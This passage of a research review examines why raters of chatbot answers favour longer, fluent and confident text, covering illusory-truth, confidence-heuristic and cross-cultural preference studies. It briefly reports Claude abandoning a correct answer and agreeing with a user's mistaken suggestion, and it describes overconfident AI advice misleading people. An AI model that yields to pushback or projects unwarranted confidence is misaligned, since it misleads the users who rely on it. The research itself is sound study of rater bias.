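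Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, directly varied the length of models' explanations. They asked 301 native English speakers in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, early models from OpenAI and Google. Each model answered the question first and wrote its explanation in response to a second request, so the explanation's length could not affect whether the answer was right.

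Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people could tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. The researchers could see the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, but participants saw only the text. These probabilities are often fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given a 70% probability are right. In the paper's illustrative example, a model assigns its answer a 46% chance of being right, and a person who reads the explanation puts it at 95%. The calibration gap is the difference in calibration between the model's confidence and people's confidence in the model. The discrimination gap is how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than people's confidence does.

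In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and overestimated how often the answers were right. In the second, 179 people read explanations of three lengths and three degrees of certainty. Longer explanations raised their confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. Wording also strongly affected trust. Participants trusted answers less when the explanation began with a phrase such as "I am not sure the answer is A", according to a summary by UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work. When Steyvers and colleagues matched these phrases to the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

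This is the clearest evidence that people credit length itself, because the participants only had to judge correctness and had no reason to reward an explanation for being interesting or pleasant to read. A long explanation might reasonably persuade someone of a right answer, but the models also wrote long explanations for their wrong answers, and they were right only 50% to 63% of the time on the questions the researchers selected.

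The experiment has limits as evidence about preference data. Participants judged one answer at a time rather than choosing between a long and a short one. Most of them lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had little besides the explanation to judge by. Current models are right far more often, so trusting their answers is less of a mistake, but their accuracy doesn't help readers spot the remaining errors.

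However, extra words do not always help. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and an AI assistant then argued that the experts were exaggerating. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some illustrated them with references to the participant's job or hobbies. These references made each answer about 21 words longer and added nothing about the flood barrier or the budget.

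In a neutral tone, the longer answers were less persuasive than the plain ones, lowering confidence in the experts by about 7 fewer points on a 100-point scale. Yazan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material may have diluted the arguments, an effect that psychologists have found elsewhere. But the same kind of addition did not make answers less persuasive when the assistant used a warm tone, with praise and emojis, so the result could also be due to a clash between personal remarks and an impersonal tone.

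The experiment does not rule out an effect of length. The personal references changed both the length and the readability of the answers, and the warm tone also changed readability. When Yazan and colleagues controlled for length and readability, neither the references nor the warm tone had a clear effect alone, but the effect of combining them remained. They acknowledge that their data cannot separate these influences.

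The two experiments are compatible if people give credit for words that look like reasons. A longer explanation of why an answer is right looks like extra evidence, whereas a comparison between flood barriers and someone's hobby does not. Nobody has tested this directly, and it fits poorly with Sabouri and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which participants most liked the advice that surrounded the relevant evidence with distracting context. Padding may please readers even when it does not persuade them, and preference data mainly record what readers like.

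### How much of the length effect is bias?

The win rate of longer answers doesn't show how much raters reward length beyond what it adds. In the score equation, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.39. If doubling an answer's length adds 0.2 points of true quality, the remaining 0.19 points, about half of the gap, are bias. But if the longer answer contains more mistakes and is really 0.2 points worse, the same win rate implies a bias of 0.59 points, which is larger than the gap itself.

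Wu and Aji's crowd workers ranked long answers with major errors above short correct ones, so length must have outweighed the loss of accuracy in their judgments. The clinicians mostly chose answers that they also rated at least as accurate as the ones they rejected, so a bias toward length could explain less of their preference, unless length also inflated their accuracy ratings.

If raters are judging only whether an answer is right, and a longer explanation makes them trust right and wrong answers alike more, that extra trust is bias. Longer answers deserve some of the credit they get for length when people vote for the better answer overall. The clinical data suggest they could deserve most of it, but that estimate covers length, clarity and completeness together and comes from specialists judging medical advice. It shouldn't be applied to the 9.6 points that doubling an answer's length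 seems to earn among the French site's visitors.

We don't have even a rough estimate of how much people reward formatting beyond what it adds. When one answer was visibly more structured, people chose it 62% to 75% of the time, but the answers also differed in content. A cleaner test would show people the same sentences with and without headings and lists, then ask one group which version is easier to use and another group how likely the claims are to be true. Only believing the claims more when they are formatted would clearly be a bias.

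## Why do people take confident and fluent text for true?

Readers usually can't tell directly whether a claim is true, so they judge it by signs that have gone along with truth in their experience, such as how easy the text is to take in and how sure its author sounds. Relying on these signs makes some sense with human authors, because writing clearly about a subject takes knowledge, and people who bluff risk being caught. The signs are much less reliable with chatbots, which can write a wrong answer as smoothly and confidently as a right one.

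### How ease comes to feel like truth

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for the feeling of ease a person has while taking something in. The many sources of this feeling include contrast between text and background, readable fonts and handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021, *Metacognitive experiences as information*).

The classic experiment varied only the colour of the text. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some appeared in colours that stood out against a white screen, such as red, and others in fainter ones, such as yellow. Participants judged the faint statements true about as often as chance would predict and the clear ones significantly more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement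 was true. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

Wording can make a statement seem truer in the same way. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which people found "Birds of a feather flock together" truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly", which means the same but doesn't rhyme.

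*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* offers the explanation that people notice a feeling more readily than its cause. A coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, so ease is sometimes a fair sign of quality. But text in a clear colour also feels easy to read, and readers don't distinguish the two sources of ease. According to Reber and Unkelbach, the effect is especially strong when the ease is unexpected, for instance when an easy statement follows several harder ones. Raters might therefore give a smooth answer extra credit when it appears next to a clumsy one, although these experiments used short statements, not pairs of chatbot answers.

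### Repetition and the illusory truth effect

The best-studied source of ease is repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the classic demonstration, by Hasher and colleagues in 1977, participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). One was the false claim that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. In a later session, they rated repeated statements higher than new ones.

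Reber and Unkelbach report a more recent experiment that shows the size of the effect. Seventy-one students saw 60 statements, and half an hour later they judged whether those and 60 new ones were true. They judged 58.7% of the familiar statements true. Half of the 120 statements were true, but they were so obscure that their truth made no difference to the students' judgments.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeating a statement raised its truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for small studies with weak results often going unpublished. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues had put the effect between 0.39 and 0.50, depending on the method. Repetition raised ratings of true and false statements about equally. Individual studies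 have found the effect even in people who knew the relevant facts and in people who were paid to be accurate.

The effect depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a statement. It was 0.42 when their first task was unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting the statement was, but only 0.10 when they had to judge whether it was true. General warnings that some statements might be false made no measurable difference.

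Raters seldom see the same chatbot claim in two sessions, but a long answer may state its conclusion, explain it and then state it again. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) found that the more often people saw a trivia statement, up to 27 times, the truer they thought it was. Paraphrases seem to raise perceived truth as much as exact repeats do, though Ye and colleagues had only 16 measurements of paraphrase. Restating a claim within one answer may have the same effect, but this is a guess.

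Fluency may not be the whole explanation. In referential theory, which Ye and colleagues also discuss, repeating a statement strengthens the links in memory between its ideas, so the statement seems to fit better with what the person already knows. Both explanations could be right, but referential theory accounts less well for the colour experiment, because a bright font adds no links between Osorno and Chile.

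### The confidence heuristic

Confident text seems true for a different reason, which is that people assume a more confident speaker knows more. This assumption is called the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, each of whom had estimated the chances that several stocks would rise. One adviser was well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme estimates than the results justified.

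Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. They also thought this adviser knew more. In the third, the adviser's confidence also affected how many forecasts students thought had been right. If a stock rises, forecasts that gave a rise a 60% or a 95% chance were both on the right side, but the bolder one seems to leave a stronger impression of success. The students' preference came with mistaken beliefs about the advisers, so it was not only a taste for a decisive manner.

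The same thing happens with advice from AI. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that people accepted an AI system's recommendations more often when it expressed high confidence, even when the recommendations were wrong. People also considered the system more useful when it expressed high confidence. When it expressed low confidence, this led people to reject correct recommendations.

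### Judging a hidden quality by visible cues

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century, describes both habits. It covers any case where people judge something they cannot observe (the distal criterion) from signs they can observe (proximal cues). Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) apply the model to judgements of truth, with fluency as the cue.

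Reber and Unkelbach use a study of causes of death to illustrate how a cue can mislead. Stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but the news covered homicide far more. Someone who judged frequency by the news stories they remembered would get the order wrong, even with a perfect memory.

Accuracy therefore depends on two links, one between the cue and the truth and one between the cue and the judgement. In the simplest case, with a single cue and linear relationships,

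r(judgement, truth) = r(cue, truth) × r(cue, judgement),

where r is a correlation. Suppose that polish correlates at 0.5 with correctness, and raters' scores correlate at 0.8 with polish. Their scores then correlate at 0.40 with correctness. If the first correlation falls to 0.1 because wrong answers have become just as polished, the result falls to 0.08, although the raters judge exactly as they did before.

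The score equation treats true quality, q, as if raters could see it. A rater who cannot check the facts has to estimate q, and may sensibly use polish to do so. That rater then has a positive weight on polish and will choose some polished wrong answers, and so is biased in the equation's sense without being careless or foolish.

Raters also have a practical reason to rely on polish. They can see an answer's length and headings at a glance and its tone from the first sentence, but checking a single fact may take minutes. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 raters read 1,000 pairs of answers, using blurred text that became readable only under the mouse pointer. Raters often chose before they had finished reading. They skipped words mostly near the ends of answers, and skipped more in the answer they rejected (22 on average) than in the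 one they chose (16). They went back to the chosen answer in 38% of cases and to the rejected one in 25%, and the researchers suggest they may have wanted to confirm their choice.

If a rater stops before the last paragraph, an error there can have little effect on the vote, but the paragraph still makes the answer look longer. Stopping early is reasonable when an answer is hopeless, and the blurred text made reading slower than usual. The pay also left little time for checking. Raters earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, or at most 30 cents a pair. If they had checked ten claims in each answer and spent a minute on each claim, they would have earned less than a dollar an hour.

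Polished text may also remove the doubt that would make someone check it. *The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024) reports that repeating a statement makes people more confident in their judgments of it, whether or not it is true. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study in which the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% when people had AI advice. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9% because people trusted wrong advice, but their confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

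### Is the habit irrational?

Reber and Unkelbach argue that believing fluent statements is justified as long as most of the statements a person meets are true. Suppose that 90% of the statements someone has heard before are true, and that this person accepts 60% of them purely because they feel familiar. The person will be right about

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

of them, which is better than guessing. If only 30% were true, the same habit would give 46%. Reber and Unkelbach think the share is usually high, because speakers mostly say what they believe. A true figure also has one version while a false one has many, so people should hear the true one more often. They name advertising and political campaigns as exceptions.

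This is a good defence of believing familiar statements, but a weak one of preferring the more fluent of two answers. The calculation assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. On that assumption, fluency doesn't help to tell them apart, and the 58% comes entirely from the high share of true statements. For a rater's choice to be justified, fluency has to be more common among right answers than among wrong ones. Bayes' theorem expresses this as

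odds of truth, given fluency = prior odds × P(fluent | true) / P(fluent | false).

Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, and human authors write 80% of their right answers smoothly but only 40% of their wrong ones. A smooth answer is then twice as likely to be right as wrong. If a chatbot writes 98% of both kinds smoothly, its smooth answers are as likely to be wrong as right. Fluency could still help in some cases, because an answer that contradicts itself is harder to follow and must contain a mistake.

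Confidence has a similar defence among people. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, showed that listeners punish a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. In two versions, the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left the victim's room. Students found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted uncertainty, unless they read about this mistake, in which case they found the confident witness less credible. In the second experiment, 103 people believed the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident until they learned that both had made a mistake about something else that day.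 They then found the less confident witness more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people rely on a speaker's confidence when they have nothing else to go on, but switch to the speaker's record once they learn how well that person's confidence matches the facts. The risk of being caught gives human speakers a reason not to bluff, though it doesn't always work. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an eyewitness who hesitantly picked a suspect could become far more certain by the trial because an investigator had said the choice was correct.

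A rater comparing anonymous chatbot answers usually can't check the chatbots' track records and doesn't later find out which answers were wrong. The wording may also reveal little about whether an answer is true. In an example from Mishra's *Honest Non-Signals* (2026), Anthropic's chatbot Claude correctly picked out the larger of two circles. When Mishra asked whether this wasn't a well-known illusion, Claude apologised and said just as plainly that the circles were the same size.

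None of this makes it irrational to believe a fluent chatbot that is usually right, but its accuracy justifies that trust, not its style.

### Confidence that people read into AI

People may also assume that an AI system is confident before it has said how sure it is. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched an agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident it seemed from 0 to 100. The agent was supposedly another person or a robot, but the same rules generated the accuracy and speed of both. In the first experiment, with 113 participants, the confidence rating was 54.2 for the robot and 45.7 for the person.

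The gap remained when Colombatto and Fleming removed the robot's picture and called the robot a computer algorithm. The gap was smaller when the task was to choose the country with the larger or smaller population (63.2 for the algorithm, 59.1 for the person), and there was no overall difference when the task was to recognise emotions in faces. In another experiment, participants changed their answers more often on an algorithm's advice than on a person's.

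The last of the seven experiments tested why people see AI as confident. Participants first saw one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54% right. The two then performed equally well, but participants still saw the one with the better record as more confident (58.9 versus 55.1). Part of the confidence that people see in AI therefore comes from their belief that it is accurate.

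These agents made simple choices and wrote no text, so the results may not fully apply to chatbots. The effect also would not favour one chatbot answer over another, since raters know that both come from AI, but it could make them less inclined to check either.

Participants also took faster choices as a sign of confidence. But visitors to the French site compar:IA were less likely to prefer a text when it appeared almost instantly. Perhaps people see a quick choice as certain but a quickly written text as careless, in which case how they interpret speed depends on what they have learned to expect.

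### Universal or learned?

If the link between ease and truth is innate, it should appear everywhere, but if people learn it, it could differ between cultures and they could unlearn it. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, found that training can reverse the link. One group saw true statements, such as "A day has 24 h.", in colours that were easy to read and false ones, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold.", in colours that were hard to read. Another group saw the opposite pairing. Both groups then judged obscure claims, such as one about how cactuses reproduce. The first group judged the easy-to-read claims true more often, as people usually do, while the second group judged the hard-to-read ones true more often. In Unkelbach's work, training with colour also reversed the usual tendency to judge repeated claims true, but later experiments did not find this transfer.

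Ordinary experience can teach similar lessons. Reber and Unkelbach point out that practised readers of murder mysteries distrust the obvious solution. Learning also seems to affect how people treat confidence. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited speakers whose confidence did not match their accuracy, but children aged five and six did not. Adults also differ from one another. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself was very certain.

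However, people can learn the same habit separately. If most statements are true in most places, and people who know a subject usually speak about it more fluently, then children in very different countries will learn to trust fluent speech. To unlearn the habit, they need feedback when fluent claims turn out to be false, which raters seldom get.

Culture could also change which text feels fluent, even if people everywhere trust fluent text for the same reason. Reber and Unkelbach suggest that people in a monarchy easily accept claims in its favour partly because they have always lived with such claims. Similarly, a reader may find a style of argument easy because it was common at school, and a second-language reader may struggle with idioms that a native speaker enjoys. Raters would then all reward ease but disagree about which answer is easier. In the score equation, the shared reward for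 ease is part of w, and the differences in experience are part of dᵢ.

The laboratory evidence is too narrow to show how large each part is. Studies have found the illusory truth effect in people aged 5 to 80, but Ye and colleagues counted 96 studies from Europe and North America and only one from Asia.

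## Do people from different countries and backgrounds share these biases?

People from many countries reward longer answers, and they seem to differ mainly in how strongly they do so. There is less evidence about confident wording. People using English, French, German and Japanese mostly relied on answers that sounded sure, but expressions of doubt reduced that reliance less in Japanese than in English. People disagree much more openly about values and manner, such as whether a chatbot should sound like a friend, but these disagreements are poor predictors of how people respond to polished answers.

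### Two international collections of ratings

Much of the evidence comes from two public datasets. PRISM, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, covers more countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the crowd-work website Prolific. They recruited 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, roughly matching the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and the rest through 33 smaller national studies.

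Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold six conversations with AI models: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about a subject that divides people in the participant's community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The researchers wanted to see how people's own standards differ. They therefore deliberately did not define a good answer, so a PRISM rater who gives extra points for length is not breaking any instruction.

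The sample included people from 75 countries, but it was less global than that sounds. Everyone spoke English, and White, Western and educated people were overrepresented. Some of the national variety also came from people who had moved abroad, since the participants whose ratings researchers later analysed lived in only 35 countries.

Community Alignment covers fewer countries but more languages. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, present 233,319 comparisons by raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a balance of ages, genders and ethnic groups in each country. In a separate survey they ran, the polling company YouGov questioned nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Participants read the answers in their own languages.

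### Length in the PRISM ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives the most detailed analysis of polish in PRISM. It uses 29,347 ratings by 1,396 participants and compares only answers that the same person rated in reply to the same message, so a generous rater or an easy question could not distort the results. It also adjusts for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared on the screen, so the estimates do not simply reflect better models writing more. The earlier estimate from the French site compar:IA lacked this adjustment.

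They measured twelve features of each answer. The table shows how the rating changed when one feature rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between answers to the same message) and the others stayed the same.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
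| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest effect, although the survey that participants filled in beforehand did not include it. The effect was still modest compared with the typical gap of 52 points between a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation. Together, the twelve features, the model's identity and the answer's position explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and the rest came from other factors or noise.

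The preference for length was weaker, at 1.84 points, later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model. It was stronger when the participant's message was long or the subject was controversial, which suggests that the length people want depends on the request.

Participants also seemed to take length as a sign of accuracy. After each conversation, they rated their favourite answer on several qualities, including how "factual and informative" it was. That rating was higher when the favourite was longer than its rivals, but it hardly depended on the density of numbers and names, Chen and colleagues' rough measure of factual content. This looks like a bias, but a longer answer with the same density contains more facts in total, so it may have been more informative. The rating does not separate informativeness from accuracy.

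PRISM's design makes it even harder to call the preference for longer answers a bias. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not influence the ratings, but the median answer still had 57 words. Participants were mostly choosing between short answers and slightly longer ones, and an extra sentence may well have been useful. In written comments, 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at least once, while 7% asked for shorter ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the automatic method for finding these requests missed most of them. People who want an extra sentence may not want several extra paragraphs, so the results may not apply to the much longer answers that chatbots often give.

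The preference for longer answers lasted. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants, from 52 countries, about two years after the original ratings. Each participant wrote an opening message and picked a favourite from the answers of four models, all based on Meta's Llama. For every extra 100 characters, an answer's odds of being picked were 1.57 times as high. Among four otherwise equally attractive answers, one that was 100 characters longer than the rest would be picked about 34% of the time instead of 25%. The answers averaged between 262 and 355 characters, depending on the model, so 100 characters was a large addition. Better content could again explain part of the effect.

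### How many people reward length?

Chen and colleagues' estimates make it more likely that nearly everyone likes longer answers a little than that most people like them a lot and a large minority dislikes them. Either pattern could produce the same average preference. To compare people who use the slider differently, the researchers divided each person's ratings by how much that person's ratings usually varied. On this scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17.

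If the weights follow a normal distribution, the share of people with a weight above zero is

Φ(0.23 / 0.17) = Φ(1.35) ≈ 0.91,

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. So about 91% of participants would reward length to some degree, and 9% would mark it down. About two thirds of participants would have weights between 0.06 and 0.40. Among those people, the strongest enthusiasts for length give it more than six times as much credit as the most indifferent, but they all lean the same way.

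The 91% includes people who reward length for good reasons. Suppose half of the average weight, 0.115, is fair credit for the content that extra words bring, and everyone should give this same amount. The average bias is then also 0.115, and 75% of people overvalue length (Φ(0.115 / 0.17) ≈ 0.75). If all of the average weight were deserved, half of the participants would overvalue length and half would undervalue it, so there would be no shared bias. We can't tell from ratings alone which case is real, because Ferrara and colleagues proved that a preference everyone shares looks the same as quality.

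The estimate of 0.17 is also less certain than the average. It comes from one type of statistical model, which assumes the normal distribution used above. The model performed well when Chen and colleagues tested it on simulated data, but a second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm that people differ at all. They could estimate how much people differ overall, but not which individuals made up the 9%. When they estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation across features of 0.02. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, and for most features the weight varied at least as much from one conversation to the next as it did between people.

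However, some of the differences are real, since they match what people said they wanted. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But how participants ranked general qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and safety did not help predict how much they rewarded length.

Demographic information did not improve predictions either. Chen and colleagues' model that treated all participants alike correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher in 65.8% of cases. When they added participants' demographic details and experience with AI, accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points. Extra information can make predictions worse if a model learns coincidences from it. For example, if the few Chileans in the training data happened to like lists, the model might predict that all other Chileans do too.

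This is evidence against large differences between groups, but it doesn't rule out moderate ones. Outside the United Kingdom and the United States, PRISM has too few people per country to estimate national preferences well. The test also combined all the demographic details, so noise from the irrelevant ones could have hidden the effect of a useful one. Still, if national background strongly shaped people's ratings, it should have improved the predictions at least a little.

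### Separating shared preferences from personal ones

Length is only one feature, and people might share a liking for it while disagreeing about everything else. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for personal preferences of any kind, without choosing the features in advance. They started with an existing reward model, which turns each answer into a list of 4,096 numbers. Their method then learns how to convert those numbers into a score for each person:

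score(u, a) = e(a) · V(w̄ + δᵤ).

- e(a) is the list of numbers that describes answer a.
- V condenses the list into a small set of traits, which are the same for everyone.
- w̄ is the weight that the population as a whole gives to each trait.
- δᵤ is how far the weights of person u depart from the population's.

The last two terms play the same roles as w and dᵢ in the score equation, but they cover every trait at once rather than just polish. A person's weight can be negative, so the method can represent someone who dislikes what others like. Eldagla and colleagues call the shared part the population direction. To test what the personal part contributes, they set every δᵤ to zero after training and checked whether the predictions got worse.

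In Community Alignment, the full method correctly predicted about 67% of comparisons it had not seen in training, and removing the personal part changed this by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal part did not help even for the raters with the most data, some of whom had made more than 250 comparisons. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, the weights learned from one person's choices predicted that person's other choices no better than the weights learned from a randomly chosen stranger's choices.

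A failure to find personal preferences might only mean that the method cannot detect them. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known tastes, who disagreed about which answer was better in 37% of the pairs. A single set of weights for all users was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, while personal weights were right 91% of the time. In another check, they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore recover strong personal tastes even from the few comparisons that each PRISM participant made.

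Eldagla and colleagues also tested the shared part on new people. They trained the method on 140 people in Community Alignment, and the population's weights predicted the choices of 60 others just as well. Adjusting the weights to each new person's first five choices made the predictions slightly worse, because five choices contain more noise than information.

### Why this does not show that everyone agrees

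The method still got about a third of the Community Alignment comparisons wrong. Random noise could explain many of those errors, but so could personal preferences that are weaker than the planted ones or that depend on the subject. For example, someone might want a long answer about a legal problem and a short one about dinner. Eldagla and colleagues say they have not ruled out preferences that are weaker or take a different form. Their tests on Community Alignment also covered only 200 people and only English text, although the dataset is multilingual.

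Another reason is that the test counts only which answer wins. If two answers are otherwise equal, a person who gives length a weight of 0.06 and a person who gives it 0.40 will both pick the longer one, so personal weights add nothing to the prediction. The difference matters only when length competes with something else, such as relevance. A personal model can therefore be only slightly more accurate even when people differ several-fold in how much they reward a feature. On this interpretation, Eldagla and colleagues' result fits well with Chen and colleagues' finding that most people have the same direction of preference on length but differ in its strength.

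Experiments with real users also suggest that some preferences are personal. In the follow-up to PRISM, Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everyone's ratings and another that also adjusted to each participant. Participants rated the adjusted model 1.46 points higher out of 100, a small but statistically significant difference. When they picked a favourite first answer, they chose the adjusted model's 31.8% of the time and the general model's 28.5%, where chance would be 25%. The general model learned from people who often want contradictory things, but its answers suited most individuals nearly as well as tailored ones.

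The method can show that people's preferences have much in common, but not how much of that common part is a mistake. The shared direction combines everything that raters reward, which probably includes relevance and correct facts as well as length and lists. If all raters were perfectly accurate judges of a single standard of quality, the method would also find a strong shared direction and no personal one. Eldagla and colleagues tried to identify what the shared direction contains by comparing it with eleven named concepts. But each concept's representation depended on which AI model wrote its example texts, and the choice of model changed the results by more than the similarities they were trying to measure.

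### Confident wording in four languages

Tone could vary between cultures more than length does, because languages have different conventions for expressing doubt. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reviews research showing that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases such as "I think" or "maybe", while German speakers tend to use more expressions of certainty. A rater who knows these conventions should give the same literal words different weight in each language.

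To test this, Rathi and colleagues recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese at an advanced level, with 45 people for each language pair. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Below each question was the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", without the answer. Participants decided whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Because the same people made decisions in both languages, a difference between the languages could not come from one group being more trusting than another.

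The table shows how often participants relied on replies that expressed strong certainty, and how often OpenAI's GPT-4o was wrong when it expressed strong certainty in a separate test with exam questions.

| Language | Relied on confident replies | GPT-4o's confident replies that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% |
| French | 55% | 16% |
| German | 62% | 15% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% |

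People relied on confident replies more often than not in all four languages. The English figure averages all three groups of participants, so differences between the rows may reflect the people as well as the language. The French-speaking group relied on confident wording about as much in French as in English, so its lower figure probably reflects more cautious people rather than the French language. However, the German speakers trusted confident wording less in German than in English, and the Japanese speakers trusted it more in Japanese.

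The Japanese speakers also relied more on doubtful replies in Japanese than on those in English. Rathi and colleagues attribute this to how often Japanese speakers hedge, which makes each hedge less informative. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, where 59% of the markers it used expressed weak certainty. This protected Japanese users less than one might expect, because they discounted the hedges. The same reasoning could explain the German result, since emphatic words also lose force when they are common.

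Multiplying the two columns gives Rathi and colleagues' estimate of how often people would rely on a confident answer that is wrong, which is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are a rough guide, because the two columns come from different questions and GPT-4o is much less accurate than current models. How people interpret phrases like "I'm certain" may change more slowly than model accuracy.

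These results support a shared tendency to trust AI that sounds sure, but they don't show that the confident tone caused the trust. The questions were hard, so many people may have relied on the AI because they didn't know the answers. Earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people trusted plain replies, with no marker of confidence or doubt, even more than emphatic ones. The gap in reliance between confident and doubtful replies in each language would be a better measure of the bias. Reliance in Japanese was higher than in English for every type of marker, so the gap could be about the same size in both languages.

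Participants also never saw complete answers or compared two of them the way raters do. They were all fluent in English, so they may have learned to judge confidence as English speakers do. People who speak only Japanese could respond differently.

### Repetition and fluency outside the West

The tendency to believe familiar statements extends beyond Europe and North America. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested it with 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Participants first saw 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. Some psychologists describe thinking in non-Western cultures as more holistic, meaning that people pay more attention to context. Such people might rely less on whether a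 statement feels familiar, so the results could have differed from those of Western studies.

The effect appeared in both countries. Among people who had first rated only how interesting the headlines were, repetition made false headlines 4.4% more likely to be judged true in India and 7.0% more likely in the Philippines. These are relative increases, equal to only a few percentage points.

Lin and colleagues also studied professional content moderators, who decide which posts to remove from online platforms. The moderators worked for the outsourcing company TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines. In an experiment, 199 of them judged 45.3% of new headlines and 48.5% of repeated ones to be true, about the same effect as in the general population. Moderators do work more like an AI rater's than students do, but their experience of judging content all day did not protect them. Participants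 did resist the effect if they had judged the headlines' accuracy when they first saw them.

The experiments had no Western group to compare with, and they tested repetition, which is only one source of fluency. They make it more plausible that people everywhere favor what is easy to process, but they leave open whether the same text feels easy to everyone. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) offers a hint that it does not. In that study, 57 people, 24 of whom had a first language other than English, evaluated AI answers that another model had rewritten to remove harmful content. Participants marked answers down for minor grammatical errors, and their native language influenced their ratings. With so few people spread over more than a dozen languages, the study cannot show what each language group found fluent.

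*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of languages. Its 19 participants, all native speakers who studied or worked with language models, compared human and AI texts in nine languages. Overall, they preferred each about equally often, but when they could not clearly tell which text was which, they tended to favour the AI's. AI prose may therefore appeal to readers in many languages when they don't hold its origin against it. But some languages had only one participant, so the results for those languages could reflect that person's taste rather than a national one.

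### Where people do disagree

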